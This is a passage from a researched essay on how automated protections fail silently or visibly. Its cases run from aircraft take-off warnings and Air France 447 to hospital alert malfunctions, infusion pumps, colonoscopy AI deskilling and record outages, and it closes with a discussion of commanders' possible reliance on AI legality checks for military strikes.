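There is no evidence that either pilot was counting on the take-off warning. They seem to have believed that they had set the flaps, and colleagues described the captain as meticulous. Unlike the Asiana pilots, neither survived to tell investigators what he had expected. The accident is therefore strong evidence that a protection can lapse unnoticed, but only weak evidence about whether pilots rely on it. On every earlier flight with the flaps set correctly, the warning would have been silent whether or not it worked.

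### The hot probe and the shared relay

In 2011, the Spanish accident investigation commission (CIAIAC) published *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP*. Much of the technical analysis concerns one relay, an electrically operated switch labelled R2-5. When the aircraft is on the ground, this relay turns the take-off warning on and the probe's heater off. In flight it does the reverse.

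If the relay stuck in its in-flight position, the probe would overheat on the ground and the take-off warning would be disabled. The hot probe could therefore have been a sign that the warning was not working. When the investigators simulated a loss of power to the relay on a similar aircraft, the warning failed, and the only indication in the cockpit was a high probe temperature. Neither the Spanair pilots nor the technicians knew of the connection.

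Maintenance records also link the relay to both faults. Operators reported 103 cases of abnormal probe temperatures to Boeing between 2000 and 2008, and replacing the relay fixed 71 of them. Lacagnina adds that replacing the relay also fixed 13 failures of the take-off warning that crews found in pre-flight checks, and four cases in which both faults appeared together.

The relay from the wreckage only partly fits this explanation. CIAIAC found that the contacts controlling the heater had at some time fused together and separated again, which would explain the hot probe. But when investigators clamped those contacts shut, the contacts for the take-off warning still worked normally. The relay's coil was also sound, and it probably had not lost power, because the flight recorder showed other equipment on the same supply working.

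A broken wire or a faulty switch on the throttle levers could also have silenced the warning. The crash and fire had destroyed most of the evidence, and the commission concluded that it could not reliably establish the cause. A hot probe is still a good reason to test the take-off warning on this type of aircraft, but nobody has shown that the same fault caused both problems at Madrid.

Spanair required crews to test the warning only before the first flight of the day, and this was the aircraft's second. The pilots had probably tested it that morning in Barcelona. The recorder showed that the probe had also overheated on the ground several times in the preceding days, but never on a day's first flight. If an intermittent fault was disabling the warning at those times, every scheduled test would have missed it.

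Since the 1987 Detroit crash, the manufacturer had recommended a test before every flight. Investigators of that crash never learned whether the circuit breaker supplying the warning had failed or someone had opened it. A year later, a Delta Air Lines 727 crashed at Dallas with its flaps and slats wrongly set, killing 14 people. Its warning failed because a switch connected to one of the throttles had not closed.

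Regulators had accepted the take-off warning as a back-up for the crew and classed it as non-essential, so it did not need a duplicate circuit or any indication that it had failed. Yet airlines were not allowed to fly with the warning out of order. CIAIAC pointed out that this was inconsistent, since a crew can obey that rule only if they know the warning has failed. It recommended that no single failure should disable such a warning, or that the crew should get a clear message when it fails.

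Two months after the Madrid accident, European regulators made it compulsory to test the take-off warning before every flight. In July 2009, another Spanair crew noticed a hot probe while taxiing at Palma, remembered the accident and tested the warning, which did not work. They checked the flaps and flew to Barcelona anyway. Mechanics there tested the warning hours later and found nothing wrong with it, but replaced the relay as a precaution. The probe did not overheat again.

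### Lanzarote, 2007

Fourteen months before the Madrid accident, an MD-83 with 146 people on board took off from Lanzarote without flaps or slats, and its take-off warning was also silent. This time the investigators found the cause. *Report IN-022/2007* (2009), by the same Spanish commission, traces the failure to a circuit breaker that mechanics in Madrid had opened overnight to test the strobe lights, a test that their check did not call for. They left the breaker open and untagged. When it is open, many of the aircraft's systems behave as if the aircraft is flying.

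The crew flew to Lanzarote in the morning without incident, although the take-off warning was not working. On the next take-off, they forgot to extend the flaps. The aircraft rolled 63 degrees right and 60 degrees left, and it kept rolling from side to side until it passed 200 knots. The pilots then regained control and landed with nobody hurt.

The Lanzarote crew had some signs of the lapse. Several fault indications appeared before both flights, including one for a stall warning fault that should have kept the aircraft on the ground. The copilot tried to reset the systems, and neither pilot looked for the cause. None of the indications was for the take-off warning itself, so the pilots would have needed some knowledge of the wiring to make the connection. They also skipped the checklist test of the take-off warning before both flights.

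Testing the warning would have revealed the problem in seconds. The pilots who failed to set the flaps had also failed to run that test, so they did not know that the warning would not remind them. An airline that treats the checklist and the warning as independent safeguards will underestimate the risk if the same haste or poor discipline can defeat both.

The open breaker was also easy to overlook. The white band that shows when it is out had turned grey with use, and the crew had trouble finding the breaker even after mechanics told them by telephone where to look. The day before, another crew had turned back with the same indications, and mechanics had closed the same breaker.

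### Alerts that stopped in Boston

In February 2013, Adam Wright of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston was demonstrating the hospital's record system and tried to show an alert about amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that can damage the thyroid. The alert prompts doctors to order a thyroid test if a patient has taken the drug for at least a year and has not had one in the past year. He opened the records of several test patients who met these conditions, but no alert appeared.

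Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, traced the failure of an amiodarone alert to November 2009, when someone changed the system's internal code for the drug from 40 to 7099. The alert still used the old code. Patients already taking the drug kept that code, so their doctors still got alerts, and new patients would not have triggered any in their first year on it even with a working alert. The number of alerts slowly declined as new patients replaced old ones. Over more than three years, the system produced about 29% fewer alerts than it should have.

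After this discovery, the researchers graphed the history of all 201 active alerts. The graphs showed that an alert telling doctors to order the lead tests Massachusetts law requires for two-year-olds had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011. Someone had added conditions about the child's sex and smoking status but left the values blank, so no child could meet them. Somebody later removed the conditions, again without recording it. The researchers had to restore old backup tapes to work out what had happened.

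They also investigated two malfunctions that produced too many alerts:

| Alert | Cause | Effect | Duration | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | Changed drug code | 29% too few | 39 months | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Edited rule | None at all | 850 days | Graph of alert rates, after the alert had resumed |
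| All reminders | Software upgrade | About three times too many | A few days | Immediate complaints from users |
| Aspirin and similar drugs for heart disease | Failure of a drug classification service | Almost four times too many | 19 days | Complaints almost at once |

The software upgrade produced reminders to order mammograms and cervical smears for a two-month-old boy. Any doctor would report those reminders, but when a reminder about lead fails to appear, the doctor sees no error to report.

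The lead alert failed to appear an estimated 176,708 times. The number of children affected was much smaller, because the same child could trigger the alert several times in a visit. Doctors may also have ordered many of the tests without the alert. The study shows how long a lapse can last, but Wright and colleagues counted missing alerts rather than missed tests, so they did not measure how much harm the lapse did.

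The team then surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospitals' clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one malfunction, and about two-thirds saw one at least once a year. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users' reports, and only nine from ongoing tests of the system. Eighteen had little or no confidence that their procedures would catch every malfunction before it reached users. The sample was small and not representative, and the survey probably undercounts silent failures because these officers relied mainly on users' reports.

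Later work suggests that the Boston cases were typical. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found similar patterns across organisations and record systems, including changed codes, software upgrades and rules copied incorrectly between systems. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, described nine malfunctions involving the codes for how a patient receives a drug, such as by mouth or into a vein. Some caused false alerts and others suppressed real ones.

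*Leveraging 10 Days of Alert Malfunction* (2026) describes a more recent, noisy malfunction, in which a new alert appeared 1,866 times in five days at an organisation with well-established procedures for managing alerts. Clinicians dismissed 91% of them and complained that the alerts disrupted their work. The organisation withdrew the alert within ten days, whereas the lead alert in Boston was missing for 85 times as long.

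### Counting alerts in Oregon

The Boston hospital had written its own record system, so its problems might not have applied to commercial products. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues looked for the same failures at Oregon Health and Science University, which used software from Epic (*Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, 2017). One of them examined graphs of 226 alert rules over five years and picked out 21 with suspicious changes. The team found that four were malfunctions and eight had innocent explanations, but couldn't explain the other nine.

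Neither users nor analysts had noticed any of the four malfunctions. One alert was supposed to stop patients from leaving hospital without a flu vaccination that a doctor had ordered. Staff switched it off at the end of each flu season, and in two years nobody switched it back on. Another reminded staff to record cancer patients' height, which they need to calculate chemotherapy doses. It stopped when the hospital closed the clinic's entry in the scheduling system. A third, about a blood thinner, dropped from 60–100 alerts a month to fewer than ten after pharmacy staff updated a list of drugs. Only the fourth malfunction produced extra alerts.

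Kassakian and colleagues estimate that a site with more than 200 alert rules will find one or two malfunctions a year. If all nine unexplained changes were also malfunctions, the same calculation would give nearly four a year.

Checking hundreds of graphs by eye is slow, so the team also tried control charts, a statistical method from manufacturing. A control chart flags a count that strays too far from its average, or that stays on one side of the average for too long. The method worked on only 154 of the rules, because the others had no stable history to compare with. In those rules, it flagged 18 of the 19 suspicious changes the reviewer had seen and missed one, in an alert that appeared fewer than ten times a day. It also flagged 44 rules in which the reviewer had seen nothing wrong.

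The figure of 18 out of 19 measures agreement with one expert's visual judgment, not success at finding real malfunctions. Both the expert and the charts might miss a slow decline like the one in the amiodarone alert. Even so, a hospital can run such charts automatically, and finding alerts that have stopped working is well worth a few dozen false leads over five years.

### Out-of-date pump libraries

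Hospitals can send new drug libraries to their pumps wirelessly, but the pumps may not use them. A pump that misses an update applies incorrect limits only to drugs whose limits have since changed. Bouchard, a pharmacist who manages the pump library at the University of Wisconsin's hospitals, explains that updating most pumps takes several steps and that the person using the pump has to activate the new version. A nurse in the middle of treating a patient has little reason to do so. The hospital improved its activation rates, but still depended on users to activate updates.

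*Prevalence of wireless smart-pump drug library update delays* (DeLaurentis, Hsu and Bitan, 2018) covered 12 health systems over two years and found delays in 11. The median delay in these 11 systems ranged from 22 to 192 days, and the longest delay was 661 days. The study measured each delay up to the last alert from the old library, so a single forgotten pump could make a whole system look slow. But this method also misses pumps that ran an old library without raising an alert.

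*Investigating Delays in Updates to Infusion Pump Drug Limit Libraries*, a study of a single hospital by DeLaurentis, Hsu and colleagues, found that 31% of infusions started with an outdated library. The outdated libraries also produced 22.6% of all alerts, so some of the warnings nurses saw may have been based on limits the hospital had already abandoned.

Harm seems to have been rare. *Unintended patient safety risks* covers three hospitals in one health system, which released 25 drug library updates in two years. After a release, it took at least six days for half the pumps to receive the new version. According to AHRQ PSNet's summary of the study, outdated limits led to missing alerts in two cases involving high-risk drugs, and neither patient was harmed. Stale data may be more dangerous where the facts change faster than recommended doses do, as they can in a military target database.

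### How often to test

Testing limits how long a silent lapse can last. Suppose that a protection fails at random, on average once every two years, and that nobody notices until the next test. A failure is equally likely to happen at any point between tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval. If λ is the failure rate and T is the time between tests, the share of time for which the protection is dead is approximately

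λT/2.

If λ is 0.5 a year and the test is monthly, T is one-twelfth of a year and the protection is not working about 2% of the time. A daily test reduces this to about 0.07%. The formula is accurate only when failures between tests are unlikely. For a yearly test it gives 25%, while the exact figure is about 21%.

| Time between tests | Share of time dead |
|---|---|
| One day | 0.07% |
| One week | 0.5% |
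| One month | 2% |
| One year | 21% |

If an aircraft's take-off warning were dead 0.07% of the time, it would be dead on about one take-off in 1,460. If crews also forgot the flaps once in every 10,000 take-offs, and the two events were unrelated, both would happen on about one take-off in 15 million. For an aircraft that makes four flights a day, testing the warning before each flight would reduce this to about one in 58 million. These failure and error rates are invented, and Lanzarote shows that the two events can be related. The airline's testing schedule doesn't help when a crew skips both the test and the flaps on the same morning.

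The formula also assumes that the test detects every failure, but a test can miss an intermittent fault, as apparently happened in Barcelona, or a fault outside what it checks. At the Boston hospital, a test patient whose record still held the old code for amiodarone would have triggered the alert every time, while the alert did not appear for real patients with the new code. To test it properly, someone would have had to enter a new prescription for the drug and make the record look a year old.

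### How long must silence last?

Instead of testing a protection, operators can watch for its alerts to stop. If a working protection raises alerts at random, averaging r a day, the chance that it raises none for t days is e^(−rt). This falls to 1% when rt reaches 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. Operators therefore have to wait 4.6/r days without an alert before they can conclude, at the 99% confidence level, that the protection has failed.

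| Alerts from a working protection | Silence needed |
|---|---|
| 208 a day (the lead alert in Boston) | About half an hour |
| 30 a day | Under 4 hours |
| 1 a week | 32 days |
| 1 a year | 4.6 years |
| 1 a decade | 46 years |

Someone counting the lead alerts could thus have detected the failure on the first day, even allowing for nights and weekends, when fewer children visit. It lasted 850 days because nobody was counting. No single doctor saw 208 alerts a day, and a doctor who normally saw one a week would have had to keep track through a month without any to detect the failure.

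A partial failure takes longer to detect than a complete one. If the number of alerts falls by 29%, as it did for amiodarone, a simple statistical test needs a period in which about 60 alerts should have appeared, compared with fewer than five if the alerts stop completely. In practice it would need more, because numbers vary with the day of the week and the decline was gradual. Failures in seasonal alerts are even harder to detect, since a lack of flu reminders in July doesn't indicate a fault.

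The 99% figure means that a working protection would stay silent for that long only 1% of the time, not that the protection is 99% certain to be dead. If protections rarely fail, most such silences happen by chance. For example, a protection tested daily has a one in 1,460 chance of being dead when the silence begins, and after 4.6/r days without an alert, that chance is still only about 6%. Reaching 99% takes 11.9/r days, which is under ten hours at 30 alerts a day but 119 years at one a decade.

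Pooling records helps detect some failures. If each of 1,000 aircraft triggered a protection once a decade, the fleet would produce 100 events a year, and a software fault that disabled the protection on all of them would stand out after 17 days without any. But a frozen sensor or an open breaker affects a single aircraft, and the other 999 would keep producing events. Pooling works better in hospitals, where one edited rule silences the alert for every doctor at once.

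The rarer the danger a protection guards against, the harder it is to notice that the protection has stopped working, unless someone tests it, for instance by planting a dangerous order among the real ones. A protection that normally acts once a decade could be broken for an aircraft's entire working life before its inactivity suggested a fault.

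## How operators perform once the protection is gone

An alarm that sounded whenever a protection failed would have alerted the operators in the Boston and Lanzarote cases, where the lapses went unannounced for a long time. But such an alarm mainly helps operators notice a lapse. They also have to understand what the protection was doing and still have the skill to work without it.

In an example with invented figures, operators notice 5% of silent lapses, understand what they have lost in 70% of the lapses they notice, and can cope with 80% of the lapses they understand. They then handle about 3% of lapses well (0.05 × 0.7 × 0.8). If an alarm made them notice 99% of lapses, they would handle 55% well. They would still mishandle almost half, and a louder alarm would hardly help because they already notice almost every lapse. The crash of Air France 447 shows how operators can fail to understand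 a lapse, and fail to cope with it, even after it is announced.

### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The one flying had 807 hours on the A330, and the other had 4,479.

The aircraft measures its speed with Pitot probes, small tubes that face the oncoming air. According to BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), ice crystals probably blocked them. The speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls reverted from normal to alternate law, which has no stall protection.

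| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Pilot flying takes control, corrects a roll and pulls the nose up; stall warning sounds briefly, twice |
| 11 s | His colleague says they have lost the speeds, then "alternate law protections" |
| 31 s | Left-hand speed display is correct again, at 223 knots, about 50 knots slower than before |
| 46 s | Stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds |
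| About 1 min | Aircraft reaches its highest point, about 38,000 ft |
| 1 min 37 s | Captain returns; soon afterwards the aircraft is falling at 10,000 ft a minute |
| 4 min 23 s | Aircraft hits the sea |

The pilot flying raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed as it gained height. The other copilot saw the climb and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose, but not enough. When the stall warning returned, neither copilot mentioned it, and the pilot flying applied full thrust and pulled back again.

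The stall warning then stopped working properly. To prevent false alarms, the computers reject angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed is below 60 knots. The aircraft was now so deeply stalled that its measured speed fell below that limit, and the warning went silent. When the pilot flying later pushed the stick forward, which was the correct action, the speed readings became valid and the warning started again. All 228 people on board died.

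### What the crew may have believed

BEA attributes the accident to a sequence of events. The speed readings failed, and the pilot's inputs destabilised the aircraft. The crew did not connect the lost speeds with the procedure for them. The copilot who was not flying noticed the climb late, and his colleague did not correct it enough. The crew then failed to recognise the approaching stall and, later, the stall itself. BEA does not include a belief that the aircraft could not stall in this sequence.

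BEA's investigators wrote that the pilot flying may not have fully understood the change to alternate law, and so may have shared "the common belief that the aeroplane could not stall". They gave no figure for how many pilots hold that belief. *Time to Reflect* (Rosenkrans, 2012) quotes Sébastien David, who led BEA's human factors group, as saying of the crew's understanding of alternate law, "We don't really know how far".

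BEA's other explanations for the response to the stall warning do not depend on reliance:

- The two brief warnings at the start may have made the later one seem false. Crews in earlier incidents with unreliable speeds had often doubted the stall warning too.
- The flight director bars, which the crew had not switched off, at times indicated nose-up.
- The pilot flying seems to have feared that the aircraft was going too fast. He reduced thrust shortly before the long warning, and later tried to extend the speed brakes.
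- Under extreme stress, the copilots may not have taken in the sound at all.

His use of full thrust is ambiguous. It suggests that he took the warning seriously, at least for a moment, which is evidence against his firmly believing that a stall was impossible. But full thrust with the nose high is also close to what pilots had learned to do at low altitude, and to the escape maneuver that, according to Voss, some pilots expected envelope protection to fly for them. It is reasonable to conjecture that he relied on the protection, but the evidence is much weaker than the Asiana crew's own statements.

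It is clearer that the cockpit gave the pilot little help in understanding the lapse. The message for alternate law read "PROT LOST", although the aircraft still limited structural loads. Apart from a small red flag beside the speed scale, nothing showed which version of alternate law was active. Unlike a conventional aircraft, this one did not tend to lower its nose as it slowed or let the pilot feel the change through the controls.

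### Trained for a different emergency

Both copilots had practised the procedure for unreliable airspeed readings in a simulator within the previous six months, but neither had practised it, or flying by hand, at high altitude, according to BEA's *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011).

The difference in altitude is important because a one-degree rise in angle of attack reduces speed by about 5 knots on approach but about 25 knots in cruise. The cruise angle is also only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that triggers the stall warning. The copilots had done their stall exercises, which concentrated on how the protections work in normal law, at around 10,000 feet. When they practised approaching a stall in alternate law, they knew the warning was coming and had prepared their response.

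The emergency initially required little skill with the stick. In alternate law the aircraft still holds roughly level flight if the pilot leaves the pitch alone, so the pilot flying mainly had to keep the wings level with small movements. Other crews had lost their speed readings at cruising altitude in the same family of aircraft and landed safely. This crew did not understand what had failed or how little they needed to do about it.

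### Which flying skills last

Stephen Casner, a NASA psychologist, and his colleagues tested this distinction in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation, graded their flying, and asked them what they were thinking about as they flew.

The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, choosing the next navigational step, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks. This is a correlation in a small sample, but it fits the attentional account of complacency,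 since a pilot who stops following what the automation does gets no practice at the thinking it replaces.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) found more decay in manual control when they tested 126 airline pilots, who flew an approach by hand in a simulator using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, followed the approach path less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice mattered more than time since initial training. The two results are compatible, since a pilot can fly less precisely than a well-practised colleague and still be good enough. Neither study reproduced a sudden loss of protections at 35,000 feet.

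Surprise can also worsen performance. In a 2013 experiment, Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that airlines regularly train for, including a stall. The pilots responded well and similarly when the emergencies came in the usual training format, but their responses were worse and varied widely when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. An airline's training records could therefore overstate how reliably a pilot will respond when a protection disappears without warning.

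### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Doctors examining the bowel look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one, is a standard measure of performance. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera passes.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. Doctors could see whether the software was marking the screen, so each examination without it was in effect an announced lapse. The 19 doctors had been in practice for almost 28 years on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

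In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients examined without AI, or 22.4%. The difference was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. Detection of advanced adenomas, which are closer to becoming cancer, did not change, but the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

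Doctors were not randomly assigned to work with or without exposure to AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed to workload, because the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that adjusting for age and sex did not account for. Detection rates also fell most at the two centres where they were initially highest, as would be expected if those early results were partly luck.

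Doctors using the AI software in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would lower detection rates both with and without the software. So would less careful searching by the doctors, if the software only partly made up for it. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

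Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that people with decades of experience could lose skill in three months and suggested that they had changed their habits instead. An earlier experiment cited by Budzyń and colleagues found that doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was helping, which could become a habit. In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may shift their effort to other parts of the examination, and that this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the ability to work without AI. In reply, the Polish researchers described their study as hypothesis-generating.

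Later work has not reproduced the fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
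|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times their original odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), compared with the Polish estimate of 0.69. The Norwegian result therefore makes a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely for these doctors, but a smaller fall remains plausible.

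The Norwegian study is not an exact replication of the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped altogether, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is removed. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no measurable benefit from the software, so they may never have relied on it. The Norwegian study counted only larger polyps, which could hide a decline in finding small adenomas.

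Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied an arrangement closer to the Polish one, a Japanese centre that had AI in half its examination rooms. They compared 4,712 matched patients over three years. Detection without AI did not decline, although doctors may have improved for other reasons during that time, which would have masked a loss. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a 2026 letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors working without AI found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancers. It suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths, which would be a harm of having the protection rather than of losing it.

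In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats the Polish result as early evidence that does not establish how large or lasting the effect is. Considered with the Norwegian and Japanese results, the best reading is that experienced doctors can search less well on days without AI, but that nobody has shown this to be usual.

### Hospitals without their computers

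When a hospital's record system goes down, the failure is obvious to staff. Doctors write orders on paper and get no warning about an allergy, a drug interaction or an excessive dose. Nurses can't scan a barcode to check a drug against the order. Test results arrive by telephone or by hand instead of on a screen that flags the abnormal ones.

Such outages are common. Sittig, Gonzalez and Singh surveyed 50 US healthcare institutions for a 2014 paper. Over three years, 96% had at least one unplanned outage, and 70% had one that lasted more than eight hours. Three institutions reported injuries to patients.

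Larsen, Fong and colleagues (2018) searched 80,381 safety reports for *Implications of electronic health record downtime* and found 76 that explicitly involved an outage. Of these, 37 concerned laboratory orders and results, and 11 ordering or giving drugs. Mistaken patient identity and poor communication were common problems. Staff had no outage procedure or did not follow the one they had in 35 of the reports, and they carried one out successfully in only 21.

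Outages occupy very little time, so 76 reports out of 80,000 may not be a low number. A system that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about nine hours a year. If that were true here, outages would account for roughly their proportionate share of reports. Staff struggling with paper during an outage may also file fewer reports than usual.

Ransomware attacks, in which criminals disable computers and demand payment, cause much longer outages. In May 2024, an attack on Ascension, a large US hospital chain, cut hospitals off from their electronic records for weeks. Clinicians described the results to Rachana Pradhan and Kate Wells, reporting for KFF Health News and NPR. An intensive care nurse in Kansas almost gave a patient the wrong drug because she could not scan it as usual. Another Kansas nurse almost gave a baby the wrong dose of a narcotic because of confusing paperwork. In Detroit,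 a patient received a narcotic meant for someone else and ended up on a ventilator. Ascension said that its staff were trained for such disruptions.

The two Kansas nurses caught their mistakes unaided, so these near misses are also evidence that they had kept some of their skill. The accounts can't show how often other nurses failed to catch theirs.

An outage can also remove a safeguard that staff had not thought of as one. After a ransomware attack on an Alabama hospital in 2019, the fetal heart monitors still worked at the bedside, but their readings no longer appeared at the nurses' station, where several people could see them. A mother sued, alleging that staff had therefore missed signs of distress in her baby, who was born with severe brain damage and later died. The hospital denied wrongdoing. If the allegation is right, the staff knew the display was off but did not find another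 way to have more than one person watch each baby's readings.

Evidence on deaths is mixed. Health economists Hannah Neprash, Claire McGlave and Sayeh Nikpay estimated in 2023 that deaths among older Americans already in hospital when a ransomware attack began rose from about 3 in 100 patients to about 4 in 100. Ghafur and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths at the English hospitals infected by the WannaCry attack of 2017. Harrison and colleagues (2019) studied operations that coincided with shorter outages at a US hospital. They found slightly longer operations and hospital stays, but no significant difference in deaths within 30 days. One possible reason these outages did less harm is that an anaesthetist still has a working monitor and only one patient to watch.

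None of these studies isolates the effect of reliance. An outage takes away test results and medical histories as well as warnings, and even a doctor who had never seen an alert would struggle without those records. Errors would also rise because the software was no longer preventing them, even if staff were as careful as ever. At the Boston hospital where order entry more than halved medication errors, a perfect return to the old way of working would still have more than doubled the error rate. To show that reliance had added to the errors, researchers would have to find a rate higher than the one before the software was introduced.

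### Is an announced lapse safe?

People can be expected to perform worse without a useful protection than with it, so a fairer test is whether they do as well as people who never had it. The Polish doctors did not meet that standard, but the Norwegian doctors did. The hospital studies do not make this comparison, and one crew's failure over the Atlantic is not enough to estimate a failure rate. The evidence therefore does not show that announced lapses are generally safe. It also does not show that they usually end badly, because crews and hospitals that cope attract little attention.

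Warning operators that a protection has lapsed is still far better than not telling them, mainly because they can change what they attempt. During an outage, a hospital can postpone operations, send ambulances elsewhere and put a second nurse on each drug check. A pilot who learns before take-off that a protection is out of order can stay on the ground. These choices reduce the need for skills operators haven't used recently, but they require time and somewhere else to send the work. They also require people who can do the work by hand, and such people are harder to find if an organisation has cut those jobs, as a military might if it used fewer lawyers to review strikes.

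Announcing that a protection has lapsed is least useful when the fault that removes the protection also creates the emergency. At Perpignan, the message to trim the aircraft by hand appeared when the captain was already trying to recover from a stall. On Air France 447, the blocked probes took away the speed readings, the autopilot and the stall protection within seconds, and made the one remaining warning easier to doubt. In the 46 seconds between the first sign of trouble and the continuous stall warning, the crew had to read several messages, including the one announcing that the protections were gone.

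## Commanders and AI checks on the legality of orders

Crash reports, alert logs and experiments document how pilots and clinicians have worked with automated protections over decades. No similar record exists for AI legality checks on military orders, so any claim about how commanders would behave with them is a forecast. The closest evidence comes from experiments with other kinds of military AI and from strikes that went wrong under the current system of review.

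### How the US military reviews a strike now

The planners who propose a target must first establish what it is and why it is lawful to attack. They check its location against the no-strike list, a database of hospitals, schools, religious sites and other places that forces must normally leave alone. They then estimate collateral damage by assessing which civilians and civilian buildings the weapon could reach, and whether another weapon or time of day would spare them. If the expected number of civilian deaths is still high, the decision goes to a more senior commander. A military lawyer, called a judge advocate in the US forces, reviews the plan and gives advice. The commander decides, and can go ahead against that advice.

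A full review takes time, so when troops under fire call for air support, the review may consist only of a radio conversation between an aircrew and a controller on the ground.

AI already helps with parts of the process. The US Air Force has contracted for an AI assistant for its judge advocates, and some targeting software checks for collateral concerns around a proposed target. The American Maven Smart System uses AI to help identify targets. In the 2026 war against Iran, it reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment*).

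No military has publicly acknowledged fielding software that refuses a commander's order because it is unlawful. Coded locks on US nuclear weapons prevent anyone from arming them without the right code, but they would not stop an unlawful order that came with that code. Systems that would deny an engagement or refuse an illegal instruction are still proposals.

### The argument against relying on a check

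The worry about legality checks rests on four claims:

1. Commanders will take the absence of an objection as clearance.
2. The check will sometimes be blind to the facts that make an order unlawful, and nobody will be aware of it.
3. Lawyers and other reviewers will look less carefully because the software exists, or their organisations will cut their jobs.
4. The commander will remain legally responsible for the attack.

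If all four are true, an unlawful order that comes when the check can't detect it will meet less resistance than it would have before the software was installed. The person accountable for the order will also have had some reason to think the software had examined it. This argument applies even to good checks. In the gauge experiments, people monitored worst when the automation behaved consistently, so a very dependable check could encourage more reliance than a mediocre one.

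### Do officers defer to AI?

The largest military experiment so far is evidence against the idea that officers defer to software. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky reconstructed the interface and functions of a real AI system for military targeting. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used the replica to decide about strikes. Some received their information from the AI system and others from human intelligence officers.

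Participants in one study approved strikes more readily when the information came from humans, especially when many civilians were at risk. The difference disappeared when they received more detail about the basis for the information. The researchers found no automation bias, although *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) notes that this is a single study with clear limitations. A reader commenting on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), a blog post about the study, wondered whether the participants behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching.

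Kahn and colleagues found something similar in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. In each of ten rounds, the cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people of the same age from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

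When the AI was wrong and the cadets had enough information to see it, they switched to its answer about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the civilians, after adjustment for skill at the task and other differences. The researchers also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of rounds. That figure is hard to interpret because the number of rounds it covers equals the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it probably includes many in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer.

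Less reassuringly, cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. This is sensible behaviour, but a military would presumably test a legality check extensively before fielding it and tell its officers so.

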